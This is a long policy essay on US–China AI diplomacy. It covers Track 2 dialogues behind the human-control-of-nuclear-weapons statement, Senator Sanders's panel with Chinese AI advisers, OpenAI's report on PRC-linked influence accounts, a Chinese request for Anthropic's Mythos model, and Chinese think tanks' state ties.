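A reporter in Lima noted that China had recently declined to sign a document from an international meeting in Seoul that, as the reporter described it, ruled out AI in nuclear launches. The reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed and how. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making, and added only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

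In the PBS interview, Sullivan credited a series of high-level meetings with his Chinese counterpart for preparing the presidents' decision to begin AI talks. Neither he nor Stokes and Remler name unofficial (Track 2) dialogue as a source of the nuclear statement. This is weak evidence that it played no part, since negotiators naturally remember their own negotiations, and governments value Track 2 partly because they can deny any connection with it.

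### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Shanahan, the retired general in the Thailand group, gives Track 2 far more credit. He told NPR in September 2026 that the nuclear statement was possible only because of "years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level on this very topic" (*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026). The best evidence that such discussions took place comes from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

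Participants described the dialogue's history in Brookings' January 2025 webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, traced it to a July 2019 conference in Beijing that included a session on AI. People from Brookings then approached the centre's chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The first round followed in October, and the teams had met eleven times by the time of the webinar, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the work.

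Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's former under secretary for policy under Biden, had led the American team for the previous couple of years. Its other members included Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution, and Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue while at Brookings and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. The Chinese participants included Dong Ting, who studies technology and security at Xiao's centre, and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist from a Shanghai think tank. Xiao said she could draw on nearly thirty Chinese experts, who met among themselves between rounds even when they didn't attend the dialogue.

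The teams began by exchanging memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. Each side had an incentive to cut corners on safety if it believed the other didn't understand the technology and would rush ahead. Reading the other side's list of dangers made that belief harder to hold.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams also compared vocabulary. Xiao said they were encouraged by a glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary of AI terms came out in August 2024. The teams set the definitions published by American and Chinese government agencies side by side, instead of trying to write shared ones, so that each team could see what the other meant.

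Participants began discussing nuclear weapons through hypothetical scenarios. Schneider recalled that her first scenarios included AI and nuclear use, and that she had wondered whether the group was ready for the subject. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country was America and which was China, and an accident could have happened to either. This let people discuss a disaster that neither side wanted without defending their own government. In later in-person games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Lu remembered that almost everyone kept returning to the need for a human in the loop.

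The dialogue's organisers reported the result on April 5, 2024, in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams' shared conclusions included a "common understanding" that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This article is stronger evidence than anything the participants have said since the presidents met in Lima, because it appeared seven months before that meeting, so nobody could have written it to claim credit for the presidents' statement.

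In the webinar, Kahl said that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue, and "we're proud to say" that Biden and Xi had endorsed it. He did not say that the presidents got the idea from his group. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, who had paid for the project, went further and said that the progress on human control of nuclear weapons came from publishing the glossary. That seems unlikely, because none of the first six terms was specifically about nuclear weapons. The teams discussed those terms in Munich in February 2024, and they concerned matters such as autonomy, lethality and the interaction between people and machines.

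### The Thailand meeting

The evidence about the May 2024 meeting in Thailand is weaker. Only Shanahan and an unnamed former senior official described it to DefenseScoop, and both spoke before it took place. The Chinese participants remain anonymous. The group planned to turn to generative AI and the risk of chemical and biological weapons once it had finished the testing standards.

Shanahan named nuclear command and lethal autonomous weapons as subjects so serious that unofficial dialogue ought to inform official talks. That explains why he wanted to go to the Thailand meeting, but it doesn't establish that anyone discussed nuclear command there. By then, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had published their shared conclusion and American officials had publicly asked Beijing for a declaration. The meeting therefore can't have introduced the idea, although it may have given the Chinese participants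 another chance to hear it.

The interviews are more useful for showing how an idea might get from such a meeting into government. The former official said that Track 2 works by getting officials on both sides comfortable enough with a complicated subject to recommend it to their leaders. Former officials can brief their old colleagues "over a beer," and this one hoped the Chinese participants did the same at home. The American team's Pentagon meetings gave it a route into government, but nobody has described equivalent meetings in Beijing.

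### How much credit the dialogues deserve

Washington did not need private experts to come up with the principle of human control. Sullivan had made it a public aim ten months before Brookings reported the two teams' agreement. The teams may have agreed much earlier, since they had been playing nuclear scenarios for years, but no published account gives a date. The Brookings article and the Lima statement both refer to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this similarity does not prove much, because any short statement of the American position would probably have used similar words.

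If Track 2 made a difference, it was most likely on the Chinese side. Years of discussion could have made the idea familiar to experts who advise the Chinese government. American officials could also have learned from the discussions that well-connected people in Beijing did not object to the principle, which would have encouraged American negotiators to keep asking. Both explanations are plausible, but no Chinese official has publicly confirmed either.

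The Seoul episode counts against a strong version of the claim. The Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had accepted human control by April 2024, yet their government later declined to endorse it in an international document, so agreement among experts wasn't enough to secure official endorsement. Either the official negotiation changed Beijing's mind in the weeks before Lima, or Beijing had no objection to the principle and preferred to announce it alongside the United States rather than in a document with many signatories. In the second case, the experts may have read their government correctly, but the timing of the announcement still depended on diplomacy between states.

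Shanahan's claim that the statement was possible "only" through Track 2 is too strong for the evidence. It depends on what would have happened without the dialogues, and Shanahan has given years to them. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that experts from both countries discussed the question for years and found that they agreed, and that some of them had direct access to government at the time. Edelman, a member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, is similarly modest about Track 2 in general. He told Brookings that participants can't claim better access than those in official talks and can only hope to contribute better ideas.

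Xiao, a member of the dialogue, acknowledged that tension between the governments had slowed its progress and that each round of new sanctions made the meetings harder to hold. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who takes part in a dialogue on economics, told NPR that such meetings need some support from both governments. He thought they could lay groundwork and gain time but couldn't make up for a lack of leadership.

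### Military contacts after 2022

Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat, describes a clearer case of officials using an unofficial channel. China cut off direct talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council at the time. She told NPR that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how the talks might resume, including how senior the participants should be and what they should discuss. Officials then took the ideas into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to restore the talks.

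The American summary of the Lima meeting documents the outcome, listing the contacts that had resumed over the previous year, including talks between defence officials, meetings on safety at sea and calls or meetings between regional commanders. The evidence for Track 2's part in this is Beran's word. Her testimony carries more weight than Shanahan's on this point because she was inside the government and describes what officials did with the channel, whereas Shanahan infers an effect on governments from outside. But she isn't a neutral witness, because when she spoke to NPR she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues.

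Her account weakens the argument that private experts are useless or dangerous because they lack a mandate. Their lack of a mandate was useful here because it let American officials learn how Beijing might respond to a proposal without formally making one, at a time when the two militaries were not speaking. If the Chinese participants had rejected it, no government would have been publicly refused. Officials still did the actual bargaining.

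The ties to the state that hawks object to in Chinese participants can also make these dialogues useful. Beran's method would have failed if the Chinese experts had been as independent as American professors usually are, because nobody would have carried the ideas to Beijing. Any influence the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had on the nuclear statement would have depended on the same ties. Americans who want to send a message need Chinese counterparts with good government connections, but those counterparts can also report back whatever else they learn.

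A hawk can reasonably answer that Beran is describing a back channel that officials supervised. The officials chose the ideas, presumably trusted the Americans who presented them, and took over when the discussion became serious. Someone who accepts that kind of channel can still oppose meetings whose private participants choose their own agenda, but will find it hard to object to a dialogue merely because it is unofficial.

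### Policy experts and scientists

The people who worked on these questions were mostly policy experts and former officials. Kahl and Shanahan had held senior posts at the Pentagon. Schneider studies war and political psychology, and the Chinese participants in the webinar specialised in security and international affairs. Meserole is an expert on AI safety, but he joined the dialogue from a think tank, not a laboratory. The nuclear statement is therefore decent evidence for unofficial dialogue but only indirect evidence for dialogues led by scientists.

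Agreeing on the principle also required little technical knowledge. Two people can agree that a president, not a computer, should decide on nuclear war without knowing how to train a model or learning anything from each other that would help to build one. Schneider said the United States had already published and publicly discussed its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China. American participants could therefore explain their country's position at length using public material. Outsiders cannot confirm that they kept to that material, but the subject gave them little reason to go beyond it.

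Researchers would have more to contribute to the questions that the Lima statement left open. An AI system that sorts radar signals might make mistakes that a human operator would never notice, and working out how to test for them is a technical problem. The problem is also sensitive, because an adversary who knew how the system failed could try to fool it. But a retired general is more likely than a university computer scientist to have sensitive knowledge about a nuclear warning system. Excluding scientists while admitting former officials would therefore not keep out the people with the most sensitive knowledge, at least on nuclear command.

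## Chinese scientists at the Capitol, April 2026

On the evening of April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, held a public discussion between Chinese and Western experts, whereas the experts who discussed human control of nuclear weapons met in private. He questioned four speakers for about 75 minutes on a livestream from the Capitol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). He asked whether people could lose control of advanced AI and how countries might work together to prevent it.

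The two Chinese speakers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video from China, where it was seven in the morning on April 30. Some accounts give the impression that they attended in person. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, for example, places them on stage with Sanders. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Both have organised public warnings about AI. Responsible Statecraft reported that the audience in the room was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists.

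### Who Xue and Zeng are

Xue chairs China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which is backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology. He is also dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua University. Sanders also introduced him as a senior fellow at Brookings. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a member of the committee that Xue chairs. According to Sanders, he is also on the United Nations' high-level advisory board on AI.

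Critics often gave the two men grander titles. Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in the first Trump administration, called them "two top Chinese AI officials" in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026). Neither man holds a ministry post in any of these descriptions, but calling them private citizens would be equally misleading. Xue told the panel that China's approach to AI began with governance principles, which he and Zeng had worked on through the committee, and that laws followed. Fox News quotes one of the two as telling TIME that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees." The article calls him "Li" but apparently means Zeng.

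They are best described as academics who advise the Chinese state on AI policy. It is harder to say how far the state directs institutes like theirs, and a request at an unofficial meeting in Singapore that same month raised this question more sharply. The word "scientist" suits Zeng better than Xue, who told Sanders he had spent his life studying science and technology policy.

### What they told Sanders

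Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains a full transcript. Sanders began by asking whether Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he gave AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Zeng shared the concern. He said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at everything. He knew of no scientific evidence that anyone could keep such a system safe, and no practical way to do it.

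Zeng was also worried about existing AI. He thinks people credit it with an understanding it doesn't have and then let it make decisions. His institute has sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes, and he said that each matches something people already do to one another, which the systems pick up from human data. He added that nobody might ever be able to prove an AI completely safe, and compared the problem to Gödel's and Turing's discoveries about the limits of mathematics. The comparison is loose, because those results rule out certain general methods but don't show that a proof about one particular system is impossible.

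Krueger and Tegmark were more pessimistic than the Chinese guests on the panel. Krueger put the risk of catastrophe above 50 percent if nobody acts, and Tegmark thought it was well above 20 percent. Zeng politely disagreed with Krueger about where AI was heading and hoped that a future system might become "super altruistic" if people set it a better example.

Xue spoke mainly about institutions. He said international efforts were "fragmented" because the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than rules, and geopolitics keeps the leading AI countries apart. He said China writes rules quickly and revises them later, works with companies to identify risks, and avoids heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. He admitted the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there."

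Towards the end, Xue discussed relations with the United States. He thought the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" that the two countries are in an AI race. He preferred to describe a global contest to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. He then proposed "safe zones" where American, Chinese and other scientists would develop safety standards, technology and protocols together. He also wanted both countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI.

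His institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, later published a more ambitious list. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) adds mutual recognition of standards, protocols to make systems work together and shared systems for monitoring risk, none of which appears in the transcript. Mutual recognition would be a large step because each country would have to accept products that had passed the other's tests.

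Neither man mentioned export controls, which Chinese officials had complained about at length in Geneva two years earlier. Neither endorsed Sanders's proposal to stop building data centres in the United States. But Xue's remark about the race is relevant to the controls, because many in Washington support them in order to win such a race.

### The objections

Responsible Statecraft reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent attacked the event before it took place. He objected to foreign advice on American regulation and compared the event to "channeling Hugo Chavez to get advice on how to run our economy," which he said Sanders had also done twenty years earlier.

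Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina congressman, argued that China was shutting American companies out of its AI industry while Sanders offered China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI. Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had already moved to Singapore, and had barred the founders from leaving China during its review.

Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, made the strongest accusation, calling Sanders a threat to national security in a Fox Business interview. Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* reported the remark and noted that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach. Crooks and Liars (2026), a left-wing blog, quotes Crawford bringing up the senator's "history of embracing communism" and a trip to the Soviet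 Union.

Crawford had given a more useful account of the Chinese threat eight days before the panel. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), he and the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee said that China was trying to steal its way to victory through smuggling, distillation and remote access to American technology. A livestreamed conversation about extinction doesn't help China do any of those things. Senator Dave McCormick objected, Fox reported, that China has a history of espionage and of stealing intellectual property, but the conversation didn't help with those either, because everyone watching heard what Tegmark and Krueger told the Chinese speakers.

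Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called China's involvement "concerning". Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, told Stoll's outlet that Chinese leaders encourage socialist views in the United States to slow its economic and military progress. Butler called Sanders "China's useful AI idiot" in *Bernie the Dupe*, a Wall Street Journal opinion column.

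The Washington Post headlined its editorial "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Pekingnology quotes it as saying that Xue and Zeng "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails." This goes somewhat beyond the transcript. Xue listed UN bodies among the efforts that weren't working well enough, and Zeng recalled briefing the Security Council, but neither asked for the UN to write the rules. Xue's main proposal was for American and Chinese scientists to work together. The Post may have been thinking of the Chinese government's known position, since China's foreign ministry called for UN leadership after the Geneva talks.

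Sanders told his critics that if Trump and Xi could sit down together, scientists could too. He added, according to Semafor, that competition with China did not rule out cooperation to keep AI from threatening humanity. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks talking to Chinese people about AI is disloyal in itself, as some of the attacks implied. It works less well against hawks who accept only official talks, because they object that the scientists lack the authority Trump and Xi have.

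The writer Robert Wright questions the critics' motives in NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*. He singles out Nathan Leamer, who runs an advocacy group called Build American AI and mocked Sanders for letting members of "CCP-controlled organizations" join by video. Leamer's group is backed by a political fund whose donors include Andreessen's firm, Lonsdale and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Wright argues that people in the industry benefit from making cooperation with China look unpatriotic, because it discourages both international agreements and regulation at home. This interest is a reason to examine their claims closely, but it doesn't make the claims false. It also can't explain the objections of hawks such as Sobolik, who told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but found them overstated.

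### Whether the panel was a negotiation

The mandate argument applies poorly to this discussion because nobody offered anything. Sanders asked questions and four people answered. Xue's ideas for joint work came closest to a proposal, but he attached no conditions to them. According to Tsinghua, the speakers issued a "joint warning", but the transcript contains no joint text.

Beijing was also unlikely to think Sanders spoke for the US government, because a cabinet member had just denounced the event and Sanders himself told his guests that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger. He wasn't trying to pre-empt the administration either, and called press reports that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in May "a good start".

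American viewers had more reason to be confused about whom the Chinese guests represented. Sanders repeatedly said he was going "back to China" when he turned to them, and he asked Xue what China was doing to regulate AI. "China recognizes the AI risks," Xue began. He was an adviser describing his government's policy, and his answer committed nobody to anything, but a viewer could easily have taken it for a statement by the Chinese government.

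The event is harder to classify as official or unofficial. Sanders was acting as a senator, in the Capitol, which rules out both Track 2 and Track 1.5. But it wasn't official diplomacy either, because the president negotiates with other countries. The Senate can approve or reject a treaty, but one senator can't negotiate on its behalf. The event most resembled a congressional hearing with foreign witnesses, except that no other senator was there to ask unfriendly questions.

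Sanders does have a different mandate, to make American law. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to ban the construction or upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed broader rules. Chinese professors at an ordinary Track 2 meeting talk to other professors and some retired officials, whereas Xue and Zeng were talking to a legislator with a bill before Congress, and to his staff and supporters. Sanders's office is therefore a poor reason to fear an unauthorised deal, but a better reason to worry about foreign influence. Bessent's complaint about foreigners telling Americans how to regulate AI also makes more sense as a complaint about influence than about the lack of a mandate.

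In his statement of May 11, Sanders asked Trump and Xi to let scientists develop "AI redlines", or limits on dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Only governments could agree to such a treaty, and Sanders did not present the panel as a substitute for diplomacy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and tries to win conservatives over to AI safety, said in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* that the US government must speak to China from "a position of strength." He called the Chinese Communist Party an adversary but did not object to talking to it.

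### OpenAI's covert accounts

Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, linked the panel to covert Chinese campaigns. His evidence was OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI published it on June 10, six weeks after the panel and more than three weeks before Rosen's article, although he wrote that it had come out the previous week.

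The report describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI has banned. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and hid their location to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China. OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon" and thinks its operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, then posed as Americans from various backgrounds to post them on X alongside links to genuine news stories. They also tried to get ChatGPT to insult Chinese dissidents abroad.

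The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The users told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but never Xi. One described the accounts he ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI thought the group was serving the Communist Party's interests but could not establish who the operators worked for. The group had ties to a wider network of fake accounts, some of which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

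Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI gave the activity the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, a measure of how far an influence operation spreads, because it had stayed on one platform and had not reached an audience beyond its own accounts. OpenAI could not show that the campaigns had changed anyone's mind, so it stressed what they revealed about Chinese intentions.

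A hawk can point out that OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. According to its report, Chinese operators tend to use Chinese models on their own computers, so there may be larger campaigns that OpenAI would never notice. But OpenAI needs data centres and would have found it convenient to blame foreigners for the opposition to them, so its finding that the foreigners had got nowhere is easier to believe.

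The report does not mention Sanders, Xue or Zeng. The campaigns were about electricity prices and tariffs, while the Chinese speakers talked about losing control of AI. Rosen connects the two through Sanders's bill on data centres. He says that Beijing benefits from the "unwitting assistance" of progressive lawmakers, which could be true even if the lawmakers and the fake accounts did not coordinate. But if there was no coordination, the accounts don't help explain why Xue and Zeng accepted Sanders's invitation.

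Sam Lyman, a former adviser and speechwriter to Bessent, made a broader case in a report for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, arguing that actors with links to China were amplifying American opposition to data centres. He pointed to Chinese state media and to left-wing groups funded by an American millionaire in Shanghai. Domino Theory faults the report for lacking rigorous independent investigation. It also cites Samm Sacks, a scholar of US–China technology policy, who thinks Chinese state media are probably exploiting arguments Americans already have. Even Ryan Fedasiuk, one of Rosen's colleagues at the American Enterprise Institute, has warned that telling hundreds of millions of sceptical Americans that the Communist Party paid for their opinions is a losing message.

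Covert campaigns work by hiding who is speaking, so someone who sees a comic strip from an apparently ordinary American has no reason to ask what the Chinese state gains from it. But Sanders told his audience at the start that Xue chaired China's national expert committee and that Zeng was a member. Anyone who distrusts Chinese government advisers could discount what the two men said, and many people did so before either had spoken.

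Sanders asked few awkward questions, so the panel's openness protected its audience less than it could have. When he raised the effects of social media on children, Xue mentioned new Chinese rules to ensure that online information "would be accurate and be true." That would sound like censorship to many Americans, but Sanders thanked him and moved on. A commenter on Pekingnology's transcript complained that nobody had discussed how political elites might use AI to make their power permanent. The Chinese speakers' answers on that subject would have been revealing. The panel would have been more informative, and easier to defend, if Sanders had included a hawk.

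### Open advocacy that could still help Beijing

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objects to both open and hidden Chinese influence. The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates* quotes him as saying that Chinese state media have published articles "overtly attempting to divide Americans" over data centres, while others in China use "more disguised methods". By that reasoning, speeches given openly can also serve Beijing.

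The hawks' argument is strongest when it assumes that Xue and Zeng meant every word and that nobody in Beijing told them what to say. Their advice could still help China if only Americans acted on it. In the United States, voters, local protesters and members of Congress can stop a data centre. China's leaders face much less pressure of that kind and could listen to the same warnings while they carried on building. They would only need to let experts travel or appear on video when the experts' message was useful abroad.

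Sanders's bill is a concrete example of the worry, because it would restrict construction in the United States whatever China did. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the proposal "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an advantage, according to Fox News. Grogan argued in Townhall that if America slowed down, China would catch up and start setting the rules. Lyman adds that the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres while its media warn Americans that American ones are harmful.

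Butler compared Sanders to Henry Wallace, who was Franklin Roosevelt's vice president and later hoped for friendly competition with the Soviet Union. Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* quotes Butler as saying that the Soviets fooled Wallace into thinking well of them. The comparison is unkind, but it illustrates how a sincere person can be useful to a hostile state.

Some of what Xue said supports this argument. He listed Chinese laws on personal data, data security and cybersecurity, as well as temporary rules for generative AI and voluntary commitments by companies. None of these prevents a Chinese company from building a more powerful model. He also said that the system had supported "China's AI advancement in a balanced way." That is a reasonable aim for a government, but a hawk will notice that it doesn't include a plan to stop developing more powerful models.

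Xue and Zeng's actual recommendations were more even-handed. Zeng did not want anyone to build superintelligence until there was a way to keep it safe, and Xue wanted both countries to work on safety together. The treaty Sanders favours would also bind China. The hawks' fear comes true only if the United States adopts its half of the programme and China ignores its own. Sanders had proposed the American half before the panel met, so the Chinese speakers can't have given him the idea.

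The Chinese scientists gave Sanders an answer to the most common objection. Krueger told the panel that when he urges people to slow down, the "number one response" he gets is to ask about China. He and Tegmark could describe the dangers themselves, but only Chinese experts could show that people in China were frightened too. Their statements show that two prominent advisers to the Chinese state are worried, or at least willing to say so in public. Sanders never asked them whether their government would slow down, and nothing they said shows that it would.

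Official talks have an advantage here because when a Chinese official calls for restraint, an American official can ask what China will do in return and refuse to move until there is an answer. Xue and Zeng could urge Americans to be careful but could not commit China to anything. The danger is that an American audience might respond to a call for mutual restraint by accepting restraint only on the American side. A hawk's case is therefore stronger when it combines the mandate and influence arguments than when it rests on either alone.

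That danger doesn't justify keeping Chinese experts away from Congress. Legislators could guard against it more directly by making American limits depend on Chinese ones, and by asking visiting experts what evidence there is that Beijing would accept limits. Keeping Xue and Zeng off the livestream would also have done little to weaken the campaign for a slowdown, which has plenty of American supporters. For his next event, a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, Sanders invited three people who don't work for Chinese institutions: Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by AI agents at the company Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

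## A Chinese request for Mythos at an unofficial meeting in Singapore

In the same month as Sanders's livestreamed panel, the Carnegie Endowment hosted a private Track 2 dialogue in Singapore, which people from Anthropic attended. A representative of a Chinese think tank approached them and pressed for access to Mythos, the company's restricted model, but Anthropic refused. The exchange gave the hawks a better example for their case than anything said on the panel.

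The New York Times reported the exchange in May, shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing. The exchange alarmed National Security Council officials, according to Telecom Live's summary of the report, *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

Retellings soon dropped the "almost". Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump Xi meeting* says that Anthropic refused to give "Beijing" access, which presents the officials' belief about who was behind the request as fact. Telecom Live's account doesn't name the representative or the think tank, or explain how the officials reached their conclusion.

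Even so, the episode combines two of the hawks' worries. Someone who probably had government backing used a meeting of private experts to seek an American technology, and approached employees of the company that had it.

### What access would have meant

In early May, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported that only Anthropic's researchers, a few trusted partners and some vetted security researchers could use Mythos. Anthropic had said that most of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched or still within the period for reporting them privately.

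A Chinese institute could have had a defensive reason to ask for Mythos. Chinese banks and power companies use some of the same software as American ones, and Mythos could help them find flaws in it before criminals did. But a list of unpatched flaws is just as useful to an attacker, and Anthropic could not have known what a Chinese user did with it. Bloomberg reported in August, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, that Chinese officials considered models like Mythos potential offensive weapons and also asked why Anthropic had denied China access for "normal purposes". Both concerns may be sincere, but the models' potential as weapons is a good reason for Anthropic to refuse access.

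"Access" can also mean several things, and Telecom Live doesn't specify which the representative wanted. Someone who uses a model over the internet can ask it to find flaws and can try to copy some of its abilities by distillation, but the company can monitor the account and close it. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run it indefinitely and remove its safeguards. A supervised test on a few agreed programs would reveal much less than either. Online access or the weights would have been far more valuable to China than anything Anthropic's staff were likely to let slip in conversation.

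Anyone who followed Anthropic would have expected it to refuse. The company already barred people in China from using its products. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world majority-owned by Chinese entities, because it feared that foreign subsidiaries could use its technology for military purposes, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). The representative may have hoped for an exception, or may simply have seen no harm in asking.

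Washington seems to have learned more from the exchange than Beijing did. The Chinese side learned that Anthropic meant what it had said publicly, while the Americans learned that a Chinese institute, perhaps with its government's blessing, wanted Mythos enough to ask a competitor for it. Former officials make a similar case for government talks, which they think give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A hawk could fairly reply that the Singapore meeting ended well only because Anthropic has unusually strict views on China, and that another company's staff might have offered a demonstration.

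### Whether Beijing approved the request

The officials' belief is plausible. Mythos had become a national security issue within weeks, and a Chinese analyst who asked for it without permission would have risked embarrassing the government just before a summit. The complaint Bloomberg reported in August also shows that Chinese officials wanted access, although they could have started complaining only after hearing about the refusal.

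A more innocent possibility is that the representative was raising an idea that nobody had cleared. An analyst who had spent a day listening to Americans describe the dangers of a new model might well ask whether Chinese researchers could test it. Beijing might have approved something more general, for instance by telling the institute to find out whether cooperation on Mythos was possible, but not a request for access.

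Unnamed officials are also a weak source for a claim about what happened inside another government. In June the US government reportedly suspected Chinese access to Mythos. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026), the publication that carried the story could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. The suspicion may have been correct, and officials often can't publish intelligence. But outsiders have no more reason to accept the approval in Singapore as fact than to accept the June suspicion.

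Sarah Beran told NPR that American officials had used Track 2 over military talks. If Beijing did approve the request, it was using Track 2 in much the same way. The Chinese request was more objectionable because it sought a model that a private firm controlled and that could be used against American companies, while Beran's ideas concerned a meeting that both governments might want.

### How Chinese institutes are tied to the state

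Nearly every Chinese institute that discusses AI with Americans has some connection to the government, but the connections vary widely. The institute with the clearest ties to intelligence is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large foreign-policy think tank in Beijing. It is part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, but it also publishes research, receives foreign scholars and sends its own to conferences abroad.

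The link between CICIR and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) has been known for decades. The US intelligence community's Open Source Center called CICIR "MSS-affiliated" in the title of a 2011 profile. Geng Huichang, who ran CICIR in the early 1990s, became minister of state security in 2007. In *Spies and Lies* (2022), Alex Joske, an Australian researcher who works from Chinese-language sources, identifies CICIR as the ministry's eleventh bureau.

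Joske argues more broadly that the ministry has used scholarly exchange to influence foreigners as well as to collect information. One of his main examples is the China Reform Forum, a think tank that he says intelligence officers used to befriend Western scholars and officials. Its best-known idea was China's "peaceful rise", the claim that the country would grow powerful without threatening others. Joske says many foreigners who repeated this message did not know that intelligence officers were helping to spread it.

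He makes a stronger case for the ministry's involvement than for its success. Public records can show that a supposed scholar worked for an intelligence bureau, but not that Western governments would have distrusted China sooner without him. Many Westerners expected a peaceful, more liberal China because they had watched its economy open up, and others because they wanted to do business there. But the ministry's involvement is enough to justify a hawk's caution, because if officers posed as scholars in the past, Americans can't safely assume that they have stopped.

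Americans have nevertheless worked with CICIR knowing what it was. From 2009 it held a long series of meetings on cybersecurity with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Nick Hopkins reported in the Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012) that State Department and Pentagon officials had joined Chinese counterparts in two exercises organised by the two institutes. In the first, each side described how it would respond to a sophisticated computer virus. In the second, which went less well, the players knew that the other country had launched the attack.

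The American officials presumably didn't think they were meeting independent academics, and they may have valued the connection as a way to warn the people who carried out cyberattacks.

Few institutes have ties as close as CICIR's. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is a state research academy. One of its scholars, Zhao Hai, called in January 2026 for the two governments to revive their official AI talks, according to AI Safety in China. Tsinghua is a public university whose Communist Party committee has authority over its leaders. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who has chaired the university's security centre, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Sanders's guests, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, sit on an expert committee that advises the government. These connections make it likely that a person knows what the government wants to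 hear and talks to officials after a trip, but they don't show that the person collects intelligence.

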